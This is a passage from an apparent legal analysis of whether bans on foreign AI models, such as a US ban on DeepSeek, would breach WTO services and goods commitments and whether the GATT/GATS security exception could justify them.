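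Members have not restored the moratorium since. Türkiye said in May that it would not block a temporary extension, but a meeting of all members in early October ended without a decision on the moratorium, as Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports. On 30 November Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala told members that substantive talks had not resumed in any area of WTO negotiations. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026).

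Meanwhile, 23 members had pledged by May not to charge each other duties on electronic transmissions, and 67 are going ahead with an Agreement on Electronic Commerce that contains a similar rule.

Even while the moratorium was in force, it couldn't settle whether a government may ban a foreign model, because a government can promise not to charge customs duties on something and still refuse to let it in. For goods, Article XI of GATT generally prohibits import bans, but the moratorium had no equivalent rule. It was also a political commitment outside the agreements that WTO panels enforce, so no government could bring a case just because another had broken it.

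Some developing countries worried that a broad moratorium on taxing digital services might lead panels to read their services schedules as promises to admit those services, even in sectors they had deliberately kept closed. Members never agreed to read the moratorium that way. Its lapse gives governments more freedom to tax a downloaded model, but their freedom to ban one still depends on GATT and on what they promised in their services schedules.

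## What governments promised on services, and which bans break the promise

A government that has promised to admit foreign computer services may break that promise by blocking a foreign AI company's servers. But governments' promises vary widely, so a ban that clearly breaches one country's promise can hardly breach another's.

### Computer services in four schedules

Most services schedules are based on the UN's 1991 Central Product Classification (CPC). Its division 84 covers computer and related services, and the European Communities' *Coverage of CPC 84* (2002), a paper for other WTO members, reproduces it in full. Heading 842 includes designing, writing and maintaining software. Heading 843, data processing, includes "computer calculating services" and the rental of computer time. Heading 849 covers computer services not classified elsewhere.

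The sector list that negotiators worked from also put "on-line information and/or data processing" under telecoms. So processing a customer's data on a distant computer could fall under either sector, and some members made different promises for each. The table gives the market access entries for mode 1, which is supply from abroad. "None" means no limits, and "Unbound" means no promise.

| Member | Data processing, under computer services | Online data processing, under telecoms |
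|---|---|---|
| United States | "None" | "None" |
| European Union | "None" (Malta: "Unbound") | For five member states, the computer entry applies |
| China | "None" | "See mode 3" |
| India | "Unbound" | "None" |

The United States made the broadest promise. The WTO's *The United States of America Schedule of Specific Commitments* (1994) covers all computer services except airline reservation systems. Its telecoms entry includes services that use computer processing to "provide the subscriber additional, different, or restructured information". American regulators wrote that definition long before chatbots existed, but it describes them quite well. The schedule also applies to all 50 states, so a ban by Texas could breach it just as a federal ban could.

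The WTO's *European Union Schedule of Specific Commitments* (2019) covers 25 countries, including the United Kingdom, which was still an EU member. All except Malta promise full access for data processing from abroad.

China's promises, in an annex to the WTO's *Report of the Working Party on the Accession of China* (2001), depend more on the sector. Foreign companies may supply data processing from abroad without limits. But if the service counts as telecoms, the entry for supply from abroad is "See mode 3", which refers to the terms for setting up a business in China. Those terms allow only joint ventures with a foreign stake of at most 50 per cent. In the WTO's *India Schedule of Specific Commitments* (1994), by contrast, India made no promise under computer services but promised full access under telecoms.

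A panel would have to assign a hosted AI model to one sector. In *US – Gambling*, Antigua and Barbuda's challenge to American restrictions on online gambling, the Appellate Body reasoned that the same service can't belong to two sectors of a schedule, because nobody could then tell which promise applied. China has promised access if the model is a computer service, but only through joint ventures if it is a telecoms service. India has promised access only if it is a telecoms service.

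Computer services seems the better fit, because customers pay for the computing and usually have an internet connection already. But the European Communities acknowledged as early as 2002 that the two sectors were getting harder to tell apart.

### Whether promises from the 1990s cover AI

A government is bound by a promise even if it can show that it never meant to make it. The United States had opened "other recreational services (except sporting)" and argued that this didn't include gambling. The Appellate Body held that it did, whatever American negotiators had privately intended.

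The closest precedent on new technology is *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products*, which the Appellate Body decided in 2009. China had promised to let joint ventures with foreign companies distribute sound recordings, but its rules stopped foreign-invested companies from selling music online. The United States challenged those rules because it read the promise as covering recorded sound "whether as a physical or non-physical product", according to *Technological Change and the Timing of GATS Schedules* (2009), a post on a trade law blog.

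China replied that its negotiators had only physical recordings such as CDs in mind. *Data-Driven Platform as Service* recounts China's arguments that its first online music services started in the early 2000s and that its laws at the time of the negotiations dealt only with hard copies. China also argued that GATS members open their services markets gradually, through successive rounds of negotiation, so a panel shouldn't give the United States something it had failed to bargain for.

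The United States said that selling music online was an existing service delivered in a new way. If China were right, governments would have to renegotiate their schedules whenever technology changed, and could avoid their promises in the meantime. On appeal, the US trade representative's office relied on the ordinary meaning of "sound recording" and "distribution" (USTR, 2009).

The Appellate Body sided with the United States. It reasoned that the obligations in schedules continue indefinitely, and that the meaning of general terms like these can change over time. *Data-Driven Platform as Service* gives the example of Taiwan, which opened "cellular mobile phone services" when it joined the WTO in 2002. Its negotiators were thinking of 2G networks, but because they didn't write "2G" in the schedule, the promise also covers 5G and later generations.

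A government defending an AI ban could try to distinguish this case by arguing that a chatbot is a new service. A song is the same on a CD or in a file, but no service in the 1991 classification could draft a contract, translate a poem and suggest a diagnosis within a few minutes, as a chatbot can. The Appellate Body's reasoning covers new ways of supplying an old service, and it doesn't follow that members have already opened their markets to new services. But the two can be hard to tell apart. Lawyers still disagree about whether Google's search engine fits any of several headings, including data processing and database services.

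This argument is weaker for a general-purpose model that customers reach through a programming interface. The customer sends data to a server, which performs calculations on it and sends back a result. That is data processing in the ordinary sense, even if nobody in 1991 expected such impressive results. If a panel disagreed, the heading for other computer services could still apply in schedules that include it. The *US Revised Services Offer* proposed adopting the whole CPC division on computer services, which would have left even less room for gaps, but the offer never took effect because the wider trade talks failed.

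Specialized AI services are harder to classify. A footnote in the EU's WTO schedule excludes from the promise on computer services those services that computing merely makes possible, such as accounting, medical and educational services. Most EU countries have promised nothing on medical services from abroad. They could argue that a Chinese company selling AI diagnoses supplies medical care, so blocking it doesn't break the promise on computer services. They would have more trouble making that argument about a company that sells access to a general model, even if some customers ask the model about their symptoms.

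China has already changed its position on whether old promises cover newer services. When the first Trump administration moved against TikTok and WeChat in 2020, China claimed that US promises on computer services, telecoms and several other sectors covered both apps. If China challenged a ban on DeepSeek, it would probably repeat the US arguments from the online music dispute. The United States would then have to use China's arguments from that dispute, or accept that its promise covers AI and try to justify the ban under an exception.

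### Why a ban can be a quota of zero

GATS market access rules prohibit limits on the number of service suppliers "in the form of numerical quotas", but a law banning a service outright doesn't usually mention a number. In *US – Gambling*, the United States argued that its ban on remote gambling was therefore not a quota, even if its effect was to reduce the number of suppliers to zero.

The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed. It reasoned that zero is a quantity and that the rule applies to quantitative limits, however they are worded. Guidelines that negotiators used in 1993 supported this reading by giving nationality requirements for suppliers as an example of a limit "equivalent to zero quota". The panel had pointed out that otherwise a government could promise to open a sector and then ban all foreign services in it, as long as the law contained no numbers. A government that wants to keep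 a total ban can leave the sector out of its schedule.

The Appellate Body also found a breach of the separate rule against limits on the total quantity of services. It upheld the panel's finding that banning even one means of remote delivery breaches this rule, so a government that blocks a service on the internet can't argue that the company may still use the post. The United States also defended its laws on public morals grounds.

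Some trade lawyers think the Appellate Body read the word "quota" too broadly. The American laws also restricted local companies, and a country may want to ban an activity without protecting anyone's business. Irwin and Weiler (2008), in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, note that a similar ban on goods would have come under GATT's national treatment rule, which prohibits discrimination. Under the ruling, a ban on a service that a member has opened can be a breach even if it treats everyone equally.

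If the United States blocked every AI model hosted abroad, the gambling ruling would be a close precedent. The example hosted-service ban is a harder case because it blocks only one company. Other foreign suppliers can still enter in unlimited numbers, so the US government could say that it has excluded an unsuitable supplier without setting a quota. China could answer that the ban reduces that company's supply to zero and that the US promise of access made no exception for suppliers the government distrusts. The panel's finding that a ban on part of an open sector can be a breach would help China, but no WTO ruling clearly settles whether a ban on a single company counts as a quota.

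It also matters whether a ban targets users or suppliers. The panel in the gambling case found that four state laws aimed at gamblers, not at the companies taking bets, didn't fall under these two quota rules. Antigua appealed, but the Appellate Body dismissed its claims against the state laws for other reasons and didn't decide this question. A government could use the panel's finding to defend a weights ban, because such a ban mostly restricts what users may download or run.

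### Whether a Chinese and an American model are alike

To claim a breach of national treatment or MFN, a country must show that its services are treated worse than similar ones, but it doesn't have to show a quota. If the United States bans DeepSeek, China can bring a national treatment claim if a similar American model stays legal, and an MFN claim if a similar French model does. China can bring an MFN claim even against a member like India that may have promised nothing on computer services.

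In both cases the services and suppliers have to be "like". WTO adjudicators mainly look at whether they compete with each other, including what the services do, what customers use them for and how customers see them. If a Chinese and an American model wrote equally good code at a similar price, and software companies switched between them, that would be strong evidence that they are "like". The House committees' report on American companies that use Chinese models could help China prove likeness.

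The banning government would reply that the two suppliers answer to different governments. Beijing can order a Chinese company to hand over its users' data, and it requires public AI services to follow its political line. In the asbestos case, the Appellate Body accepted that a health risk can help make two products unlike, partly because it affects what buyers want. The same reasoning could apply to a supplier's home government if customers care about it. It probably matters to a law firm uploading confidential files but not to a student translating a recipe.

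With open weights, this difference matters less, because prompts need not go to China. The main remaining concerns are about the model's own behavior, such as giving politically slanted answers or writing insecure code. In a dispute over a weights ban, a government may therefore find it harder to show that a Chinese model is different, even though such a ban is harder to bring under GATS.

A panel would probably find that a Chinese and an American model with similar abilities are alike, at least for ordinary commercial uses. In *Argentina – Financial Services* (2016), the Appellate Body held that reasons for regulating belong mainly under the exceptions and don't change whether a measure discriminates. So the government would have to explain under the exceptions why its security concerns made it necessary to treat the Chinese model worse.

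### Bans by country and bans by risk

The Argentine case also shows that the wording of a ban matters. Argentina had imposed tougher rules on financial companies from countries that didn't share tax information with it. The Appellate Body said that adjudicators can presume suppliers are alike if a rule separates them purely by origin. Because Argentina's rule depended on whether a country shared information, not purely on origin, the panel should have examined how the suppliers competed before it called them alike.

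A law that bans "AI services from China" would be easy to challenge, because China wouldn't have to compare individual models in detail and the law would plainly treat Chinese suppliers worse than French ones. A government could instead ban any AI service whose operator must give user data to a foreign state without independent court review. China would then have to show that the banned and permitted services compete, and that the rule puts Chinese suppliers at a disadvantage.

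China might still win, because national treatment also covers rules that look neutral but give local companies a competitive advantage. If the rule excluded every Chinese company and no American one, a panel would ask whether officials had applied the same test to both. The government would have a much better case if it had also banned a local company with poor safeguards and cleared a Chinese company that kept its data outside China and passed an audit.

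The example bans fall between these two kinds of rule because each names one company. A government's evidence against that company would be more convincing if the government could show that it would ban a local company for the same reasons. The orders against Switzerland's Acronis and America's Anthropic would give the US government only limited help, because they cover government purchasing and contractors rather than the whole market.

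Neutral wording helps less with market access, because the gambling ruling doesn't depend on discrimination. A rule that every AI service must run on local servers would shut out supply from abroad even if it applied equally to American and Chinese companies. A licensing rule based on quality is safer. *United States Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, a legal commentary, says that rules about the quality of a service, or a supplier's ability to provide it, fall outside the market access article, though national treatment and domestic regulation duties may still apply. A government could require every foreign and local AI service to pass the same security test, but a test written so that no foreign service could ever pass would be much closer to a quota of zero.

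### What governments buy for themselves

These arguments mostly do not apply to the agency ban. Article XIII of GATS exempts a government's rules for buying services for its own purposes from MFN, market access and national treatment. A ministry can therefore refuse to buy a Chinese chatbot even if its country has promised unrestricted access for data processing. GATT has a similar exemption from national treatment for goods. GATS called for negotiations on government purchasing of services within two years of its entry into force in 1995, but they have not led to a general rule.

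The carve-out doesn't cover purchases for commercial resale or for use in supplying services for commercial sale. A ban that stopped a state-owned bank from using a Chinese model to serve paying customers could fall outside it. The House committees' proposal on critical infrastructure could too, where it applies to private companies.

The procurement carve-out may not cover a ban on free models on government devices, because it isn't clear that a government has "purchased" a service when an official downloads DeepSeek's app for nothing. Even so, a complaint would be hard to win. A ministry that tells its own staff which software to use leaves the rest of the market open, so its rule is hard to classify as a market access quota.

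In disputes over renewable energy in Canada and India, the Appellate Body held that the carve-out for goods didn't protect rules favouring local equipment, because the governments were buying electricity, not the equipment that produced it. A complainant could use the same reasoning against the third-party clause in the US order on DeepSeek, arguing that an agency buys a finished program while the order discriminates against the model used to make it. That argument is weak if the model is still inside the program and does the work the agency is paying for, but stronger if a programmer only used DeepSeek to help write the code.

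Some WTO members have accepted stricter duties in a separate treaty, the Agreement on Government Procurement. In 2023 it had 22 parties covering 49 WTO members, including the United States, the EU and its member states, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea, Australia, Switzerland and Taiwan. Parties must treat one another's suppliers no worse than local ones, but only for the agencies and services each party has listed, and usually only for contracts above a minimum value. Each party must also let suppliers challenge purchasing decisions before an independent domestic body.

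China applied to join this agreement in 2007 but is still not a party, so it can't use the agreement against the DeepSeek order. India isn't a party either. Switzerland could at least check whether the agencies and contracts affected by the Acronis order are on the American list. If Washington banned a French or Japanese model from its agencies, it could also face a complaint, although the agreement has its own security clause.

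### Which of the four bans break a promise

The agency ban probably breaches none of the main WTO duties on services, even before any exceptions are considered. A country that has joined the procurement agreement might have a claim if one of its companies were banned, but China would not, because it hasn't joined.

A ban on a hosted service is the type most likely to breach these commitments. If the United States or almost any EU country blocked a Chinese company's general-purpose model while similar local and foreign models stayed legal, China would have good claims under both national treatment and MFN, and a plausible one under market access. The United States would have similar claims if China blocked a named American company, as long as the panel treated the service as data processing under computer services. Against India, a complainant might have to rely on MFN alone.

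It is much less certain that the weights ban breaks a services promise. If the weights are goods, the ban probably breaches GATT. If they are a service, it is hard to find a matching promise, because a developer that publishes a finished file isn't obviously processing anyone's data or writing software for them. The European Communities proposed in 2002 that division 84 should cover computer programs "in and of themselves", but they defined programs as sets of instructions, and weights are numbers that a program uses. The proposal also doesn't bind other members. MFN applies even without a matching promise, but China would still have to show that the developer supplies a service when people download its model. A complaint would be strongest against the part of the ban that stops foreign companies from hosting the weights for customers.

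Whether the derivative-product ban breaks trade rules depends on what the product is and who makes it. A ban on foreign cars with the model inside probably breaches GATT. A foreign company that sells an online coding tool built on the weights may be able to rely on the same promises as any other computer services company, particularly if it is Chinese and similar American tools stay legal. If the company is Canadian, the government can argue that Canadian and American companies face the same rule and can both switch to another model. If an American company built the tool and sells it only to Americans, China has very little basis for a complaint under GATS, even if the tool depends entirely on a Chinese model.

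## The security exception and who decides when it applies

A government can try to use the security exception to defend a ban on a foreign AI model that breaks a trade rule. Its chance of success depends largely on whether a WTO panel may check that it has met the exception's conditions. The United States has long argued that panels have no such power. Every panel to rule on the question has decided that it may check some of the conditions, though it leaves others mostly to the government.

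### The exception for goods and the exception for services

The exception for goods is Article XXI of GATT, and the one for services is Article XIV *bis* of GATS. Both begin "Nothing in this Agreement shall be construed" and then list what the agreement doesn't require or prevent.

| Clause | Goods (GATT Article XXI) | Services (GATS Article XIV *bis*) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A government may withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. | Same |
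| Opening words on action | A government may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". Three headings follow. | Same |
| Heading on nuclear materials | Action relating to fissionable materials or their sources | Adds fusionable materials |
| Heading on military supply | Action relating to traffic in arms, ammunition and implements of war, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment | Action relating to services that directly or indirectly provision a military establishment |
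| Heading on emergencies | Action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations" | Same |
| United Nations | Action under UN Charter duties to maintain peace and security | Same |
| Notice | None in the article | Members must tell the Council for Trade in Services about security measures, as fully as possible, and about their end |

The goods and services texts differ mainly in the heading on military supply. Under the goods text, a government could stop a shipment of rifles, or of boots for a foreign army. The services text doesn't mention arms, but it would cover a company that runs the canteen at a naval base.

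The exception in Article 73 of TRIPS follows the goods text almost word for word. Governments kept close to the 1947 model when they wrote the services and intellectual property texts nearly fifty years later, and a trade law casebook from the Jean Monnet Program (2025) includes a question for students about why. Because the texts are so similar, lawyers can usually apply an argument about one to the others. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, from the law firm Akin Gump, applies its whole discussion equally to all three.

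No panel has yet ruled on the services version of the security exception, which matters for hosted AI services. Qatar's case against the United Arab Emirates, which covered services as well as goods, ended without a ruling after the two countries restored relations.

### The fear of a loophole in 1947

The wording goes back to an American draft for the International Trade Organization (ITO), a planned body that never opened. Negotiators took much of GATT from the charter they were writing for the ITO. At a meeting in Geneva in July 1947, the Dutch delegate, Speekenbrink, complained that he had read the emergency clause many times without finding its real meaning. He said it might be "a very big loophole in the whole Charter". The Netherlands, in his example, could call the lack of signed peace treaties an emergency and protect its farmers to secure its food supply.

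*The Drafting History of GATT Article XXI* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2018) quotes J.M. Leddy, an American negotiator, as saying that an exception for any measure relating to a member's security interests "would permit anything under the sun". The drafters had therefore limited the clause, mainly by time. They wrote "other emergency" with the years from 1939 to 1941 in mind, when the United States was not yet at war but already tightly controlled its imports and exports. They wanted to allow real security measures without letting countries disguise commercial measures as security ones.

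The Dutch delegate could not suggest better wording. The chairman added that "the atmosphere inside the ITO" would be the only effective guarantee against abuse.

Australia's delegate then asked whether a country could still complain about a security measure. The United States answered that a country harmed by an action under the exception could not claim a violation of the charter, but could seek "redress of some kind". The United States now cites this answer as evidence that panels should not look for violations in security cases. Its opponents can reply that the answer applies only if the action really falls under the exception, and that somebody has to decide whether it does.

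The American delegation had already argued about this in private. According to a historian's study of its papers, some members wanted each country to interpret the exception for itself. Others thought governments would abuse this right and ruin the charter, and one said abandoning the whole project would be better. The second group won a vote, and the delegation kept wording that let a country judge only whether its action was necessary. The papers show what the American drafters meant, but they are weaker evidence of what other governments thought they were signing, because the other delegations didn't see them.

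### Seven decades of restraint

Governments used the exception sparingly after 1947 and seldom challenged one another's use of it. *Security Exception in WTO Law*, an article on the disputes that began in the late 2010s, calls this a "culture of restraint".

The first dispute over the exception came in 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained that American export controls discriminated against Eastern Europe. The United States said that it wanted to keep militarily useful goods out of the region and that naming the most sensitive products would harm its security. Britain argued that "every country must be the judge in the last resort" of its own security, but that countries should take care not to undermine GATT. Only Czechoslovakia voted that the United States had broken its obligations, while 17 countries voted that it had not.

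Two years later, the US Congress limited imports of dairy products and justified the law by "the existing emergency in international relations". Denmark's delegate agreed with a Canadian remark that national security had little to do with controlling imports of cheese. American officials told Congress that the limits appeared to violate GATT and would give other countries an excuse to block American farm products. The US government conceded the breach, and from 1952 to 1959 GATT members allowed the Netherlands to retaliate with a quota on American flour.

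In 1970 Austria used the exception to defend limits on imported penicillin, arguing that it needed a local supply in an emergency. A group of members who reviewed the limits replied that other countries managed without them.

Most uses of the emergency clause involved armed conflict or an acute crisis. During the Falklands War in 1982, the European Communities stopped imports from Argentina and claimed an inherent right to do so without justification or approval. The United States can cite such statements as evidence that other governments once shared its view that each government is the only judge of its own security. But until 1989 a government could block any panel that a complainant requested, so it risked little by making this claim.

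### The argument over "which it considers"

The words "which it considers" give a government some freedom to judge for itself, but lawyers disagree about how much. On the narrowest reading, the government judges only whether its action is necessary. On a wider reading, it also decides what its essential security interests are. The widest reading would make the exception self-judging, because the government could also decide whether an emergency exists or whether goods are going to an army.

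The United States defends the widest reading, and told the panel in a dispute with Hong Kong that it had done so since joining GATT (USTR, *U.S. Oral Opening Statement*, 2022). USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2022) gives a grammatical argument, among others. The headings on nuclear materials and military supply directly follow the words "essential security interests", so they are naturally read as describing kinds of interest. On that reading, a government that may judge what its interests are may also judge whether they relate to uranium or weapons. The argument works less well for the heading on emergencies, because a government takes an action, not an interest, in time of war.

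Washington also appeals to sovereignty. In the steel disputes, USTR's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2021) argued that countries did not give up the right to protect themselves when they joined the WTO, and never agreed to let lawyers review how they use that right. A more practical argument is that litigation is futile because no government will withdraw a measure it believes its security requires.

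The American view still leaves a harmed country one kind of complaint. In a "non-violation" claim, a government argues that a measure, even if it breaks no rule, has taken away a benefit the government could reasonably expect from the agreement, such as sales in a market that another member had promised to open. If the claim succeeds, the other government may keep the measure but should compensate for the loss, perhaps by lowering duties on other products. *Non-Violation Claims Against National Security Measures* (2019), a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, quotes a US statement calling this the appropriate redress.

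The first WTO panel to rule on the exception rejected the American reading. Its report, *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), accepts that the grammar of the clause allows that reading but finds that the structure does not, because the three headings could not limit a government's freedom to act if the government alone decided when they applied.

The panel then looked at the headings. An outsider can determine as a matter of fact whether a war is going on, whether a government acted during it, and whether a measure relates to nuclear materials. An "emergency in international relations" is less clear, but it appears beside these other matters, and the panel thought it belonged in the same category.

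The panel also relied on the agreements' purpose of making trade more secure and predictable. If a government could escape any obligation just by declaring an emergency, its obligations would depend on its own will. The panel cited the American delegation's 1947 vote as support, and concluded that invoking the exception is not "an incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny". Of the governments that joined the case as third parties, only the United States argued that panels could not review the exception at all.

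### Four disputes

In **Russia – Traffic in Transit** (2019), Ukraine complained about Russian limits on goods crossing Russia by road and rail to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. The cargo had to go through Belarus and carry special seals, and some goods could not cross Russia without special permission. Russia said that an emergency had arisen in 2014 but would not describe it. It asked the panel a "hypothetical question" about unrest across a border, refugees and foreign sanctions, then pointed to a paper in which Ukraine had mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in eastern Ukraine.

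By December 2016 the UN General Assembly had recognized that the situation involved armed conflict, and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. On this evidence, the panel found that an emergency had existed since 2014, and said that it didn't matter which country was responsible.

Ukraine argued that Russia was really punishing it for a trade deal with the European Union. The panel agreed that some of the limits were a direct response to the deal, but thought this was only part of the explanation, since Ukraine's turn towards Europe was connected to the crisis. A commercial or political motive therefore doesn't necessarily defeat a security defence. Russia won, although the panel thought the limits would have broken GATT's transit rules in normal times.

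**Saudi Arabia – IPRs (2020).** In June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. A pirate broadcaster called beoutQ then began showing sports programmes belonging to beIN, a Qatari company. Saudi measures kept beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers to defend its rights, and the authorities did not prosecute the pirates. Qatar complained under TRIPS.

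The panel applied the test from the Russia case to the TRIPS exception and found that the break in relations was an emergency. It excused Saudi Arabia for keeping beIN away from Saudi lawyers, which was plausible as part of a policy of ending all contact with Qataris. It did not excuse the failure to prosecute beoutQ, because prosecution would not have required any contact with Qatar. The piracy also harmed companies from other countries that owned sports rights, and the panel could not see how letting the piracy continue protected Saudi Arabia from terrorism.

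**US – Steel and Aluminium Products (2022).** In 2018 the United States added duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, saying that imports threatened its national security by weakening American producers. It raised the duty on Turkish steel to 50 per cent and exempted some other countries. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each brought a case.

The United States insisted that the exception was self-judging. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2023) points out that the United States did not argue that it had acted in an emergency until its closing statements, which the complainants said was too late. The emergency it described was a worldwide excess of steelmaking capacity. It cited statements in which the G7 and other governments had called the excess a serious concern and promised to cooperate on it.

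In China's case, the WTO panel held that an emergency must be comparable to war in its effect on relations between countries, and it was not persuaded that the excess had affected them that seriously. The duties broke American tariff commitments, and the exemptions broke the most-favored-nation (MFN) rule. The other three cases ended the same way, according to Third World Network, a research and advocacy group.

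These rulings don't settle whether a government could successfully defend similar duties by citing a different emergency. *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2022) raised this question.

**US – Origin Marking (2022).** In 2020, after China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, the United States required goods made there to be labeled "China". Hong Kong, a separate WTO member, complained that goods from other members could still be labeled with the name of the member they came from. The United States answered that China's erosion of Hong Kong's autonomy and human rights threatened American security interests.

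The panel accepted that the United States and other countries were highly concerned. But it found that the situation had not reached the "requisite gravity", according to The Star's *WTO rules for Hong Kong in its trade dispute with US* (2022). The panel looked for a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations between governments, and noted that the United States still cooperated with Hong Kong and China in many areas. On this approach, a government weakens its claim of an emergency in its relations with another government if much of the relationship continues as usual.

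US ambassador María Pagán objected that the 2022 rulings seemed to make countries wait until the damage was irreparable, and to treat deterrence and preparation as irrelevant to security (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *WTO Reform Should Include Clarification of National Security Exception, U.S. Says*). The objection has some force, because a sensible government tries to act before a crisis. But the drafters limited this heading to times of war or emergency. The headings on nuclear materials and military supply have no such limit, so a government can restrict trade in uranium in peacetime.

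### What became of the rulings

| Dispute | Did the panel find an emergency? | Did the defence succeed? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia – Traffic in Transit | Yes | Yes | WTO members adopted the ruling on 26 April 2019 |
| Saudi Arabia – IPRs | Yes | For one measure of two | Saudi Arabia appealed in 2020, and the two countries ended the dispute in 2022 |
| US – Steel and Aluminium Products (four cases) | No | No | The United States appealed in January 2023 |
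| US – Origin Marking | No | No | The United States appealed in January 2023 |

The appeals went to an Appellate Body that can no longer hear them, so the only adopted ruling is one that the defending government won. The Appellate Body has never interpreted the exception, and panels don't have to follow earlier panels. Panels have broadly followed earlier ones on whether the exception is self-judging, but they don't fully agree on how serious an emergency must be. The 2019 panel's definition included "heightened tension or crisis" and general instability around a country. The 2022 rulings on steel and Hong Kong required a more serious emergency.

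The 2022 rulings appear to be the latest in which a panel tested a measure against the exception. Two panels came close in 2023, when they ruled on the duties that China and Türkiye had imposed in response to the American steel tariffs. Both countries argued that the tariffs were really "safeguards", which are temporary protection against a surge of imports and can entitle trading partners to respond. The panels disagreed because the United States had adopted the tariffs under the security exception, but they didn't decide whether the tariffs met its conditions.

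### The test that a government has to pass

When a government relies on the emergency heading, the rulings point to four conditions:

1. A war or other emergency in international relations exists as a matter of fact.
2. The government took the measure during that emergency.
3. It has stated, in good faith and specifically enough, which essential security interest the emergency threatens.
4. The measure has a plausible link to protecting that interest.

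A panel decides for itself whether the first two conditions are met. Political or economic disputes, even serious ones, are not emergencies unless they raise concerns about defence, the military, or law and order. The United States failed the first condition in the steel and Hong Kong cases, so those panels did not need to apply the last two.

The government has much more freedom on the third condition. The 2019 panel described essential security interests as those that concern a state's basic functions, such as protecting its territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home. Each country may generally decide what this means in its own situation, but it must do so in good faith. It can't relabel an ordinary trade interest, such as protecting its shoemakers, as a security interest.

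The fourth condition is also fairly easy to meet. A panel asks only whether the measure is so remote from the emergency that the government could not plausibly have adopted it for security reasons. It doesn't ask whether the measure works well or whether a milder one would do, because the words "which it considers" let the government judge necessity. This gives the defending government a major advantage over the general exceptions, under which a complainant can often win by pointing to a less restrictive alternative.

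A government that relies instead on the nuclear or military heading has to show a real connection between its action and the materials or supplies in that heading, but it doesn't have to show an emergency. A panel can also check that connection.

Under the third condition, a government must explain more the further the situation is from armed conflict. If a government closes a railway after a foreign army crosses the border, anyone can see what it is protecting. The 2019 panel called Russia's vague explanation "minimally satisfactory" and accepted it mainly because the conflict was well documented.

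When a dispute is further from war, the danger is less obvious and a government could have more motives for a ban. Suppose two countries recall their ambassadors over fishing rights, and one bans the other's tractors. Even if a panel accepted that this was an emergency, it would learn almost nothing from the words "national security". The government might have to explain that the manufacturer could switch the tractors off remotely and ruin a harvest. The panel could then judge whether the ban plausibly addressed that danger or mainly helped local tractor makers.

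A government's best evidence of a threat may be secret. The exception lets it withhold sensitive information, a right Russia relied on, but withholding information doesn't prove that an emergency exists. Russia could cite public UN resolutions and sanctions, whereas a government that learned of a threat through its spies might have little to show the panel.

### The American proposals to end review

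After the 2022 rulings, the United States set out to change how the WTO interprets the exception. In January 2023, the United States told members that letting panels judge national security had been a mistake, according to International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *National Security Disputes, Non-Violation Nullification or Impairment, and Authoritative Interpretations* (2023). It wanted an "authoritative interpretation", in which members themselves decide what a WTO rule means.

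In December 2024, the Biden administration formally proposed that a member harmed by a security measure should bring a non-violation claim (quoted in *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures*, International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2024). Panels would then help restore the balance of trade benefits without judging whether the measure was justified. The proposal also included guidelines for such claims.

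In its statement on WTO reform of 15 December 2025, the Trump administration reaffirmed each country's sovereign right to protect its essential security. In March 2026 the United States gave more detail. Under its proposed interpretation, each member would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether one of the required circumstances, such as an emergency, was present. If a member invoked the exception in a dispute, the panel would do no more than note this in its report. The interpretation would cover goods, services and intellectual property.

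Under this proposal, Russia would have won without hinting at the war in Ukraine, and the United States would have won the steel cases even though it named no convincing emergency. The 2026 paper does not repeat the Biden administration's offer of non-violation claims. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog post *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* asks whether that offer still stands. If it doesn't, a country harmed by a security measure could lose its last way to seek compensation through a WTO case.

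The United States argues that many members have taken a similar view over the decades, and that many other trade agreements leave security to governments. But its paper shows little sign of current support. The paper quotes no other government on security, although it quotes the EU or Britain in support of several other reforms, including those to the rules on MFN and on reporting trade measures.

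In the Russian case, Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan and Singapore all favoured wide freedom for governments to define their own security interests. The EU was more cautious and wanted panels to interpret the term "security interests". An agreement confirming governments' freedom on the third condition may therefore be possible, but these countries did not support giving up review of the first.

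An authoritative interpretation needs the votes of three-quarters of the members (125 of 166), and in practice members usually decide by consensus. They also may not use an interpretation to avoid the stricter rules for amending an agreement, and opponents could argue that removing review would do that. Members have not adopted the American proposal, and WTO negotiations have been stalled since the Yaoundé conference, held weeks after the March paper.

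## Whether a ban on an AI model would meet the security test

Under the panel rulings, a US ban on a Chinese AI model would have to meet all four conditions of the security test. If the United States imposed the hosted-service ban on DeepSeek and China complained under GATS, the United States would have the most trouble meeting the first condition, an emergency in international relations.

### Tension with China as an emergency

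The best American evidence concerns hacking by the Chinese state. In February 2024 US agencies reported that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport organizations, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a conflict. An alert from CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, describes state-sponsored Chinese hackers who target critical infrastructure on several continents and try to keep long-term access to its networks. FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) warns of hacking against similar targets.

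Washington could also cite the tension over Taiwan, which China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. China holds large military exercises around the island, and the United States sells it weapons. The dispute concerns defence, so it is much closer to what panels mean by an emergency than the excess of steel was. The United States has also restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, partly to slow China's military progress.

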